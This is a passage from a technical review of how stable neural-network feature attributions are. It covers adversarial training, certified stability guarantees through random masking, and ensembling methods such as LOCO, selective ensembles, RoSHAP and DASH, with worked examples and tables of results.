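| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Smoothing recovered about two thirds of the lost output stability on Fashion-MNIST and almost none on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training remained best on this measure for all three datasets. When noise was added to the image, the order reversed, with the smoothed networks' maps keeping their structure best and the ordinary networks' maps worst.

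On two of the datasets, Integrated Gradients was slightly less faithful with smoothing than with adversarial training alone. Its faithfulness fell from 0.31 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.40 to 0.38 on Imagenette, so the claim that smoothing preserves faithfulness is only roughly true.

In a survey of 65 graduate students, 58 percent found the smoothed networks' maps easiest to understand, 27 percent preferred those from adversarial training alone, and 15 percent preferred those from ordinary networks. Some said the maps from adversarial training missed structure around the object. The students could judge how the maps looked but not whether the network used that structure.

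### Why the maps become sparse

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace the sparsity to the limit on how much each pixel may change. A linear model shows why. If every input may change by up to ε, the worst change moves each one in the direction of its weight's sign, and the output moves by

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

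Resisting such changes therefore means penalizing the sum of the absolute weights, which favors solutions with many zeros. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, but their absolute values sum to 7 and 5, so the penalty is smaller for the second. If the limit applied to the length of δ instead, the worst change would be ε times the length of w, and the penalty would be the same for both gradients.

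Lunk and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. As the amount of data and the number of units grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach an optimal classifier that minimizes the average absolute sum of its gradient plus a measure of its complexity. The proof covers a close variant of standard adversarial training and doesn't extend to deep networks.

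Their experiments suggest that the effect occurs in deep networks anyway. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, more of the gradient's entries fell below a fixed threshold near zero after adversarial training. Shrinking all the gradients would also raise this count, but Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall size, rose too. As the theory predicts, Hoyer sparsity did not rise with stronger weight decay or with attacks that limited the length of δ.

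### Has the network stopped using the features?

A sparse map can mean that the explanation omits features the network uses, or that the network uses fewer features. Suppose an ordinary network uses features 1 to 4 and an adversarially trained one uses only features 1 and 2:

| Network | Features used | Features shown | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 1 to 4 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 |
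| Adversarially trained | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |

The explanations in the second and third rows look the same, but only the second row's is incomplete. The third row's explanation is complete for an auditor who wants to know what the deployed network does. A biologist looking for relevant genes still misses two candidates, because no explanation can reveal a gene that the network ignores.

The theory of sparse maps doesn't settle which of these happens. According to Lunk and colleagues, the penalty favors functions that are flat for many inputs and change mainly near the decision boundary. Some of the sparsity may therefore come from saturation, where plain gradients fail to show which features the network uses.

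A toy model provides direct evidence of lost features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained small networks to compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions if few features are active at once, which researchers call superposition. Elimadi made 30 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and made the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. He counted a feature as dropped if its weights were almost zero after training.

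The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of activity tested. At the two levels where the fewest features were active, ordinary networks dropped none. So adversarial training can make a network discard features it would otherwise represent, and an attribution that scored those features zero would be correct.

The clean split is largely a result of the experiment's design. The attack could move the input by 10 percent of its average length, roughly five to eight times the value of an active weak feature, so it could easily erase a weak feature or make an absent one seem present. It couldn't do either to a strong feature. Features in real data don't fall into two groups that differ in strength by a factor of 30. Elimadi also chose the four levels because adversarial training consistently dropped more features at those levels. The networks also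 reconstructed their inputs instead of classifying them.

Results for real images are harder to interpret. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers to rely on the same parts of an image before and after a flip or similar change. Their attribution method, LIMA, adds regions of the image one at a time until the network recognizes the class from those regions alone with a score of 0.7. Training penalizes the network when LIMA chooses different regions for the transformed image or when the chosen regions no longer reach that score. After training, the regions covered 31 percent of the image on average, down from 55 percent.

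This shows that the network needs less of the image to recognize the class, but it might still use the rest when it is available. The output also fell faster when Jiao and colleagues removed the highest-scoring regions, with the deletion score improving from 0.136 to 0.052. They interpret this as better faithfulness, but it could also mean that the network now depends on fewer regions. The faithfulness scores of Bhusal and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way, because training changes the network as well as the map.

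Testing both networks on the same altered images can show whether the one trained for stable explanations has lost features. The alteration replaces the pixels that only the ordinary network's map highlights. If the stably trained network's output doesn't change, even when the alterations are large, it has probably stopped using those pixels. If its output does change, it still uses them and its map left them out.

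### Accuracy and larger datasets

A drop in accuracy roughly indicates how much useful information a network has lost. In Bhusal and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the two smaller datasets and by more than 25 on Imagenette. The Imagenette result is surprising because the attacks could change each pixel by at most one of 255 brightness levels. Lunk and colleagues found that training with small attacks made the gradients smaller and sparser while leaving accuracy about the same, so the large drop on Imagenette may be due to the particular training setup.

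The effect of explicit penalties on accuracy also varies. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on ImageNet with several such penalties. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 82.2 percent accuracy and their own penalty 82.6 percent, while an earlier one, R2ET, gave 77.2 percent. On a subset of 100 classes, their penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.28 points and raised their stability score from 0.14 to 0.27. Two older penalties that make gradient-based maps consistent lowered accuracy there by 1.0 and 1.7 points and did not improve stability.

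That stability score measures how much the regions overlap before and after a flip, but it subtracts points for large regions. Because the regions shrank by almost half, part of the gain may come from their size. The penalty and the score also rely on the same method, LIMA. Jiao and colleagues got mixed results when they used a gradient-based method to check whether the attributions fell on the object. Their preprint still contains a note to insert the name of one metric "after it is verified", so some details may change.

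Kamath and colleagues concluded in 2024 that adversarial training makes attributions more robust on small datasets but that this advantage disappears on large ones. Their ImageNet results are more mixed than that. The table shows the average share of the top 1,000 pixels that stayed the same after random changes to the image:

| Method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.17 |
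| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.56 |

Adversarial training made two methods less stable but nearly doubled the overlap for DeepLIFT. Under a tolerant measure that accepts shifts of up to three pixels, Integrated Gradients also improved slightly, from 0.71 to 0.73. So whether the advantage of adversarial training disappears depends on the attribution method and the measure.

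Later experiments on Imagenette did find that adversarial training benefits gradients. It lowered their sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.21 in Mehrpanah and colleagues' comparison and made the maps steadier under noise in Bhusal and colleagues' tests. These images are as large as those in Kamath and colleagues' ImageNet test, so image size alone can't explain the loss there. But Imagenette has only ten classes, and the newer studies used other measures. Lunk and colleagues confirmed the sparsity on full ImageNet, but sparse maps aren't necessarily stable.

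### Stable under input changes, unstable under retraining

A penalty on attribution change compares attributions from the same network, so it may not affect how much two trained networks differ. In the duplicated-column example, the models 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ and 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ rank the columns in opposite orders. Because both models are linear, a penalty on curvature, or on changes in the gradient within a neighborhood, is zero for each and can't favor either one.

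Adversarial training with a limit on how much each feature can change doesn't help here either, because the worst change in the output is ε(|a| + |b|), which equals ε for all positive weights that add up to 1. A penalty on the squared gradient does distinguish the models. The penalty is 0.58 for the first model and 0.68 for the second. It is lowest, at 0.5, when the weights are equal, so it pushes every training run toward the same tie between the two features.

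Sparsity could even make retraining stability worse. Suppose the two columns are nearly identical sensor readings, and the second sensor reads 1 percent higher than the first in one training sample and 1 percent lower in another. A model that gets the right output with the smallest sum of absolute weights puts all its weight on whichever sensor reads higher, so the top feature switches between samples. If the model minimizes the sum of squared weights instead, both weights stay close to one half.

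Srinivas recommends making networks as smooth as possible because this makes their gradients less arbitrary. Smoothness counts against scores like sin(5x₂) + 2, whose gradient varies for no useful reason, but it doesn't distinguish between two linear models, which are equally smooth.

Lunk and colleagues trained five networks with different random seeds for each setting on CIFAR-10 and found that average sparsity was almost the same across seeds. But two equally sparse maps can highlight different pixels. To check whether the same pixels recur, researchers would need to compare the regularized networks' maps for the same image, as Black and colleagues did for ordinary networks on tabular data.

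## How many features must an explanation contain before stability can be guaranteed?

Jiao and colleagues' attribution method, LIMA, selects just enough of an image for the network to recognize the class, but revealing a little more may change the network's answer. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example in which a vision transformer classifies a picture as a goldfish. The quarter of the picture with the highest SHAP scores is enough to produce the same answer, but revealing one more patch changes the answer to "axolotl", a kind of salamander.

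Here, unlike in earlier sections, stability concerns the prediction and not the attribution. Let α be a list of ones and zeros that marks the selected features, and let x ⊙ α be the input with every unselected feature set to zero. A selection is hard stable at radius r if adding any r or fewer features leaves the predicted class unchanged. Jin and colleagues introduced a softer measure in 2025, the stability rate, which is the share of these additions that leave the class unchanged:

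$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x \odot \alpha)\big]$$

Δᵣ(α) is the set of all selections that add at most r features to α, each equally likely, and ≅ means "predicts the same class as". Hard stability means a rate of 1.

For example, take a classifier that computes s = 2a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄, where aᵢ is 1 if feature i is visible and 0 if not, and answers "yes" if s is positive. With all four features visible, s is 1 and the answer is "yes".

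| Selection | s | Lowest s after adding up to two features | Hard stable up to | τ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2} | 1 | −1 | Radius 0 | 0.57 |
| {1} | 2 | 0 | Radius 1 | 0.86 |
| {1,2} | 3 | 1 | Any radius | 1 |

Both definitions use the prediction for the selected features as the baseline, not the prediction for the full input. An empty selection can therefore be stable, because adding a few patches to a black image may not change the network's prediction. To exclude such cases, Xue and colleagues also check whether the selection gives the same class as the full input, which they call consistency. Selecting every feature always passes both tests, so a guarantee is informative only if the selection is small.

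### Smoothing by random masking

Checking every possible addition is usually impossible. With 16 of 64 patches selected, there are 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, ways to add some of the others. Xue and colleagues avoid the search by replacing the classifier h with a smoothed version:

1. Hide features at random, so that each stays visible with probability λ.
2. Run h on the masked copy.
3. Average the class probabilities over many such copies.

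The smoothed classifier is thus

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[h(x \odot s)\big], \qquad \Pr[s_i = 1] = \lambda$$

This procedure, multiplicative smoothing, averages predictions, whereas SmoothGrad averages attribution scores. It hides features instead of adding noise to the mask, because noise would leave traces of the unselected features in the classifier's input.

To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose that one more feature is revealed. In a share 1 − λ of the copies, the random mask hides that feature again, so nothing changes. In the others, a class probability can change by at most 1. The average therefore changes by at most λ, and r added features change it by at most λr. This is a Lipschitz bound with constant λ. The leading class can lose λr and the runner-up can gain λr, so the guaranteed radius is

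$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

where p_A and p_B are the two highest class probabilities for the selection. With a gap of 0.6 and λ = 1/8, the radius is 2.4, which guarantees two features.

The gap can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ). Guaranteeing stability when even one feature is added requires λ ≤ 1/2, and at exactly 1/2 it also requires complete certainty about the class. Useful guarantees need a smaller λ, which leaves very few features for the classifier to use. If a selection contains 16 patches and λ is 1/8, a copy contains only two of them on average.

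An earlier draft by Jin and colleagues shows how this affects accuracy. RoBERTa, a language model, sorted tweets into four emotions, and the vision transformer classified ImageNet photographs.

| λ | Largest possible radius | Vision transformer accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 0 | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

Xue and colleagues call the loss of accuracy small, but they fine-tuned their networks on masked inputs for each λ and still found a pronounced drop for ResNet50. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so a hospital that deploys the original network can't rely on it.

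### How large the selection has to be

An idealized case gives a minimum size. Suppose that the original classifier is certain of the class whenever it sees at least one of the k selected features, and gives all classes the same probability when it sees none. If the mask hides features independently, it hides all k with probability (1 − λ)ᵏ, so the gap is 1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ. A guarantee at radius r then requires

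$$1 - (1 - \lambda)^k \ge 2\lambda r$$

For λ = 1/8, this means at least 3 features for radius 1, 6 for radius 2 and 11 for radius 3. No selection reaches radius 4. Yet this classifier needs only one feature to recognize the class, so the size of a guaranteed selection depends partly on the method of proof and may exceed what the network needs.

Xue and colleagues measured how many features an explanation needs in real networks. For each of 250 inputs per network, they added features from the highest score down until three conditions held: the selected features alone gave the original class, adding any one more feature did not change it, and hiding any one unselected feature from the full input did not change it either. SHAP tended to need the fewest features and plain gradients the most, but the differences were small for the vision transformer and ResNet50, and Xue and colleagues don't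 consider them decisive.

With a fixed selection size, many inputs get no guarantee. On their blog, DebugML, the researchers describe a test on 2,000 ImageNet images that used λ = 1/8 and selected the top quarter of the patches by SHAP score. About 20 percent of the selections gave the original class and had a guaranteed radius of at least 1 percent of the image. The blog equates this radius with about 1,500 features (single color values), but the method hides and reveals whole patches, each with 2,352 values, or 1.6 percent of the image. So at most about a fifth of the images had a guarantee for even one added patch.

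The true radii are probably much larger than the guaranteed ones. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that change the prediction, they often had to reveal up to half of the input, though their search may have missed smaller additions that would also change it.

### Estimating the stability rate by sampling

Jin and colleagues' method works on the original classifier. It draws N random additions of up to r features, runs the classifier on each, and takes the share that leave the class unchanged as the estimate τ̂ᵣ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an average of N independent values between 0 and 1:

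$$\Pr\big[|\hat{\tau}_r - \tau_r| \ge \varepsilon\big] \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

To keep this probability below δ, set the right-hand side to at most δ and solve for N:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1, this is 3.00/0.02, or about 150 samples. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so large inputs need no more samples than small ones. Reducing the error to 0.01 with the same failure probability raises the requirement to about 15,000 samples.

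The experiments tested a vision transformer and two ResNets on 2,000 ImageNet images, each divided into 196 patches, and RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets. Each explanation selected the top 25 percent of features, or 49 patches per image. On the vision models, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method. All four beat random selections. LIME and SHAP may have an advantage because they score features by hiding parts of the input, which is also how the stability test works. On RoBERTa, the methods were hard to tell apart.

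Selections that look alike can differ greatly in stability. In one example on DebugML, LIME and SHAP highlight much the same parts of a picture, but their stability rates at radius 2 are 0.37 and 0.76. In another, LIME's selection is enough for the vision transformer to classify the image as a sea turtle, but adding three more patches changes the prediction to "coral reef". Such a change can leave the old and new classes nearly tied. In an example from the draft, the added patches made "artichoke" the top class with 50.2 percent, against 49.7 percent for the original class.

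Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two definitions with a LIME explanation of the vision transformer that is hard stable only up to radius 2. The stability rate is still informative beyond that radius, and they report it for up to 100 added patches, more than half of the image. The draft describes the radii from sampling as up to two orders of magnitude larger than those from smoothing. The two kinds of radii aren't directly comparable, because smoothing rules out every harmful addition up to its radius, whereas a high stability rate allows some.

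Sampling can't establish hard stability either, although the paper offers a certificate by that name. If the predicted class stays the same in all 150 samples, one can be 90 percent confident that no more than 1.5 percent of the possible additions change it. With 147 unselected patches, there are 10,879 possible additions at radius 2, so up to about 165 of them could still change the class. A computer could check every addition at radius 2, but there are about 19 million at radius 4.

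The stability rate is an average, so it can also stay high when a single important patch changes the prediction. If exactly one of the 147 patches does so, the rate at radius 1 is 0.993. On a chest X-ray, that patch could be the one a radiologist asks about. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are statistical and may not be enough where the stakes are high.

Larger selections tend to be more stable. The draft tested this on a ResNet18 with 50 images and random selections of 20 to 120 patches. Without smoothing, the gains in stability shrank as the selections grew. Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, also generally raised stability rates, and among the vision models the effect was clearest for the ResNets. Smoothing this mild is too weak to give useful hard guarantees, but it reduces accuracy less than stronger smoothing does.

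Jin and colleagues support this finding with a theorem about a lower bound on the stability rate. Smoothing shrinks the gap between the bound and 1 by a factor of λ, so with λ = 0.8, a bound of 0.6 rises to 0.68. A higher bound doesn't prove that the rate itself rises. In the four-feature example, averaging s over random masks multiplies it by λ, which doesn't change its sign, so all the stability rates stay the same. The theorem keeps the distance to the decision boundary fixed, but in the example smoothing shrinks that distance too.

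### What a stable selection can omit

The selection {1,2} in the four-feature example is stable at every radius, but its recall is only 0.5 because the classifier also uses features 3 and 4, which count against "yes". A stability guarantee shows that the selected features are enough to keep the prediction unchanged, so the selection can omit evidence that the network uses but that is too weak to change the result. A loan officer could not learn from such a selection what counted against an approved applicant.

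*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) proves sufficiency in a stricter sense, which requires the class to stay the same for all values of the unselected features within a given distance of the original input, not just when they are zero or at their actual values. A verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs, checks this condition. The standard procedure starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time, keeping a feature only if the remaining ones would not be sufficient without it.

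The result is irreducible but may not be the smallest sufficient set, a distinction that *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) draws. For example, suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when feature 1 is present or when features 2 and 3 are both present. The procedure ends with {2,3} if it tests feature 1 for removal first, and with {1} if it tests the others first. Both sets are irreducible and stable at any radius, yet they have no feature in common, and each omits something the classifier uses. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that finding the smallest set is computationally intractable for general networks. Neural additive models, which add up separate functions of the features, are an exception.

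The number of selected features also depends on the cutoff the user chooses. Jin and colleagues tested only the top 25 percent of features in their main comparison of methods. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) instead adds features until their combined scores reach a chosen share of the total. It proves that the number selected rarely changes between runs if the scores vary little and the total isn't close to the cutoff, although the features themselves may still differ.

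All guarantees based on masking assume that a zero means "missing". A network that never saw masked images in training may treat black patches as evidence. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls this missingness bias and reduces it with a linear correction to the logits. The correction can change the predictions for masked inputs, so the stability rate would have to be estimated again. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) addresses the problem during training by teaching networks to output a small sufficient set along with each prediction, and reports accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks.

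Finally, each guarantee covers one network and one input. In the duplicated-column example, the models x₁ and x₂ both output 1 for the input (1, 1). If an output above 0.5 means "yes", the selection {1} is stable at every radius for the first model, and {2} is for the second. Retraining could therefore replace the whole selection without weakening either guarantee. The first model's selection fails on the second model, which outputs 0 and answers "no" when x₂ is hidden. The same test on real networks takes only one run per retrained network to check whether the selection still gives the original class, and about 150 more to estimate its stability rate.

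## Does averaging over several trained networks help?

Since retraining can change which features a network uses, one remedy is to train several networks and combine them into a model ensemble. There are two ways to explain M networks f₁ to f_M. One can average their predictions and explain the combined network, or explain each network and average the explanations:

$$\phi\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} f_m\Big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \phi(f_m)$$

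For Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, explaining the average of several networks gives exactly the same scores as explaining each network and averaging the results, as Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) show in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*. This is because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. The two methods also agree for plain gradients, and for exact SHAP scores if every network uses the same background data. The output being explained must be the same one that was averaged, so the scores can differ if one averages probabilities and then explains a logit.

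Any nonlinear step also breaks it, and taking absolute values is enough. Suppose that x₁ = x₂ in every row, as in the duplicated-column example, and that an unrelated feature x₃ matters too. Two models then make the same predictions on the data, and their absolute gradients are:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model −x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of the two explanations | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
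| Explanation of the combined model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Averaging the individual models' explanations ranks x₃ last, while explaining the combined model ranks it first. Both rankings are correct. The averaged ranking describes how strongly a typical model reacts to each feature, and the combined model's ranking describes what remains after opposite reactions have partly canceled.

### Leaving out one feature at a time

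Paillard and colleagues study importance measures that depend on prediction error, which is also nonlinear. The simplest is leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. It trains one network on all the features and another without feature j, and takes the difference in expected error R:

$$\psi(j) = R(f^{-j}) - R(f)$$

The target is the LOCO value of the best possible predictors, so it measures how much a feature helps to predict the outcome rather than what a particular network computes.

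Real networks predict worse than the best possible predictor by an amount called their excess risk. Apart from sampling error in the test data, the error of a LOCO score is the excess risk without feature j minus the excess risk with it. Averaging the scores of many networks leaves this difference unchanged, but averaging their predictions cancels some of the prediction errors that contribute to it. The conference summary of *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* compares averaging predictions to having one jury hear all the witnesses, and averaging scores to having several juries hear one witness each and then pool their verdicts.

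For B networks whose outputs have a pairwise correlation of ρ, and for squared error, Paillard and colleagues derive

$$\text{error}_{\text{combined}} \approx \Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\Big)\, \text{error}_{\text{averaged}}$$

Suppose the excess risk is 0.8 with all the features and 0.3 without feature j, because a network with more inputs has more opportunity to overfit. If the feature's true importance is 0.4, its average score is 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.1, so the feature looks useless no matter how many scores we average. With ten networks and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 0.28, which shrinks the error from −0.5 to −0.14 and raises the average score to 0.26.

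The formula assumes that combining networks shrinks the variable part of both excess risks by the same factor, and that any error common to all the networks is the same with and without the feature. Without these assumptions, the advantage isn't guaranteed. Combining predictions lowers the average excess risk for any convex loss, but LOCO's error is a difference between two excess risks, so it can grow even when both fall. For example, if the excess risks fall from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.1, the error rises from 0 to 0.2. The theory also favors the combined network only if excess risk falls more slowly than 1/√n as the number of training examples n grows, which Paillard and colleagues argue is realistic for neural networks with many inputs.

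The result extends to SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to prediction error, though the usual version of SAGE requires a further assumption that rules out very strong dependence between features. Permutation measures scramble a feature and record how much the same network's error rises, so most of the excess risk cancels. In the tests of these measures, combining the networks clearly improved the predictions but barely improved the importance scores.

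The main LOCO benchmark used three artificial datasets with 20 features and 512 rows, small neural networks, and 100 random seeds. On all three, the combined network gave more accurate scores and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. For one dataset, Paillard and colleagues also split the error into bias and variance. Averaged explanations could have lower variance than the combined network's, but their bias was large enough to make them less accurate overall. Even so, the combined network's rankings agreed more across splits of the data.

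One test used breast cancer data covering 572 patients and 50 genes. Ten of the genes were known drivers of the disease, and the researchers shuffled the values of the other 40 among patients to remove their connection to the diagnosis. The drivers ranked higher when the researchers explained an ensemble of ten networks as one model than when they averaged ten explanations.

In the largest test, models predicted the body mass index of 46,382 people from proteins in their blood. The combined model explained 62 percent of the variance, compared with an average of 54 percent for its members. It also gave clear importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins related to insulin and body fat, whose scores were hard to distinguish from zero when averaged across the members. But the models were boosted trees with deliberately varied settings rather than neural networks, and nobody knows the true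 ranking of the proteins.

LOCO has a weakness that no ensemble can fix. In the table above, leaving out x₁ does not worsen the predictions because x₂ is still there, and vice versa, so both have a true LOCO importance of zero. A biologist who used LOCO to search for candidates would miss both, whereas SAGE would divide the credit between them.

### How many networks until two ensembles agree?

Earlier studies addressed a simpler question, whether two ensembles explain a case more consistently than two single networks do. In 2021, Black and colleagues introduced selective ensembles, which vote on the label and give no answer when the vote is too close. A vote is too close if a statistical test can't distinguish the split between the two leading classes from the result of fair coin tosses. With two classes and the usual 5 percent level, at least nine of ten networks must agree. With five networks,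 even a unanimous vote isn't enough, because five fair coins all land on the same side 6.25 percent of the time.

Black and colleagues drew their ensembles from hundreds of networks trained on each of seven datasets. With ten networks per ensemble, whenever two ensembles both labeled a test case, they gave it the same label. In exchange, the ensembles gave no label for 29 percent of the German Credit cases and 3 to 6 percent of the cases in the other datasets. With twenty networks, these figures fell to 17 percent and 1 to 4 percent.

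Averaging the networks' gradient maps roughly doubled the agreement between explanations on the main measures, and agreement kept rising as the ensembles grew to twenty networks. Letting the ensemble refuse to answer raised agreement further, especially on German Credit. Part of that gain comes from dropping the hardest cases, though, and applicants in those cases get neither a decision nor an explanation. The averaged gradients also don't quite describe the ensemble's vote, because the vote is constant except where it jumps from one label to another, so its gradient would be zero almost everywhere.

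Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, isolated the effect of the starting weights. They trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets and changed nothing but the seed for those weights. From these they built 50 ensembles with no members in common and compared every pair. Their strictest criterion requires both explanations to list the same top five features with the same signs. The table shows how often SmoothGrad explanations met it:

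| Dataset | Features | Single networks | Four networks | Four networks, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Adult | 6 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 23 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| German Credit | 70 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Default Credit | 90 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Averaging helped on every dataset, but on those with 70 or more features, ensembles of four networks still rarely agreed on all five. For plain gradients on Give Me Some Credit, the median agreement rate rose from 50 percent for single networks to 95 percent as the ensembles grew to as many as twenty.

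The extended ensembles in the last column include additional networks that are not each trained from scratch. Ley and colleagues train pairs of networks together with a low-loss curve that connects their weights. They then sample networks from this curve and add a little random noise to their weights. On HELOC, two trained networks extended this way reached about 40 percent agreement for plain gradients, while simple averaging needed twelve networks to reach that level.

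This study measured only agreement, not whether the explanations identified the right features. Adding more noise to the weights sometimes raised agreement while lowering accuracy, so the networks were becoming more alike partly because they were getting worse. Ley and colleagues therefore chose noise levels that lowered accuracy by no more than 1 percent.

### Finding features that single networks miss

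Averaging can also increase richness. If a share q of networks use a certain feature, the chance that at least one of M networks uses it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^M$$

If each network independently has a 30 percent chance of using a feature (q = 0.3), the chance that at least one network uses it is 30 percent with one network and 97 percent with ten. However, the feature's average score is only about 30 percent of its score in the networks that use it, so it may still miss the cutoff for the final list.

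Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, tested this on artificial data in which 25 of 500 features determined the outcome. They selected features using knockoffs, which are artificial copies that imitate the correlations among the real features but carry no extra information about the outcome. They kept a real feature only if it scored higher than its copies by a margin chosen to keep the expected share of false selections below 20 percent.

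Gyawali and colleagues saved each network after every pass through the data, for 300 settings of depth and regularization, instead of training networks with different seeds. This gave 90,000 saved versions per dataset. At one signal strength, the version with the lowest validation error found 53 percent of the relevant features. Averaging the feature scores of the 500 versions with the lowest error raised this to 56 percent, and averaging 500 versions chosen for their statistical influence on the scores raised it to 60 percent. The feature lists from five random seeds also overlapped more.

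Including bad networks in the average can remove the benefit. On protein data from 675 people with and without Alzheimer's disease, the best version selected 46 proteins. The average over all 4,000 versions selected only 8, while the two averages over 100 good versions selected 60 and 61. Nobody knows which proteins are relevant, but if the 20 percent limit on false selections held, about 48 of the 60 would be relevant, compared with about 37 of the 46.

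Reusing saved versions of a network takes almost no extra computation if one is searching through the settings anyway. But versions from one training run share their starting weights, so averaging over them may not remove all the variation that a new seed would introduce. When Gyawali and colleagues averaged over the versions within each run, attributions from networks with different starting weights agreed much more on MNIST but only slightly more on CIFAR-10.

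### A score that rewards consistency

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, retrain the model on bootstrap samples, which they draw from the data rows with replacement. Each time, they compute SHAP scores on the rows left out and add up the absolute scores of each feature. They then combine three properties of the resulting distribution:

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\, \frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

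Here P₀ⱼ is the share of runs in which feature j scores zero, mⱼ is the median of its nonzero scores, and sⱼ is the standard deviation of all its scores.

In a simulation with boosted trees, 10 of 1,000 features were relevant. An ensemble of ten retrained models ranked eight of them among the top 12, as many as an ensemble of 1,000 models did, though the larger ensemble ranked the two weakest relevant features higher. An ordinary SHAP run ranked only five among its top 12 (the paper's text reports four) and gave the strongest feature a score of zero. That feature scored above zero in all 1,000 bootstrap runs, so the ordinary run was probably untypical, and the comparison probably exaggerates how badly a single run usually does.

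The formula can also lower the ranking of relevant features. Suppose one feature always scores close to 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and another scores 20 in half of the models and 0 in the rest. Both average 10, so a plain average would rank them equally, but their RoSHAP scores are 100 and 20. Interchangeable features often follow the second pattern because each model uses one of them.

### DASH and its test for ties

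The averaging procedure of Caraker and colleagues, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), averages explanations and leaves the deployed model alone:

1. Train M models with different seeds.
2. Compute each feature's mean absolute SHAP score in every model.
3. Average these scores over the models.
4. Test every pair of features, and report a tie if the gap between them isn't clear.

For the test, let D̄ be the mean difference between the two features' scores over the M models, and s the standard deviation of that difference. The test statistic is

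$$Z = \frac{|\bar{D}|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

A value below 1.96 means a tie. Some ties are unavoidable, as the impossibility theorem implies, but others occur only because M was too small. Ties also don't always divide the features into separate groups, since feature A may tie with B, and B with C, while A clearly ranks above C.

The number of models needed follows from the earlier formula Φ(−Δ/σ) for the chance that a single model reverses two features, where Δ is their average gap and σ its standard deviation across models. Averaging divides σ by √M, so the chance becomes Φ(−Δ√M/σ). Setting this to 5 percent gives Δ√M/σ = 1.645, and therefore

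$$M = 2.71\, \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

This size doesn't match the test, however. At exactly this M, the expected Z is 1.645, below the cutoff of 1.96. The averaged scores then have the right order 95 percent of the time, but the test still reports a tie in roughly 60 percent of cases. An 80 percent chance of passing the test requires about 7.85σ²/Δ² models. For σ = 0.5:

| Gap Δ | Models for the right order | Models for passing the test |
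|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 68 | 197 |

Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating σ and Δ from a pilot run of five models and also use five models for a first test. With so few models, s is a rough estimate, which makes the cutoff of 1.96 too lenient. Two equally important features pass it about 12 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

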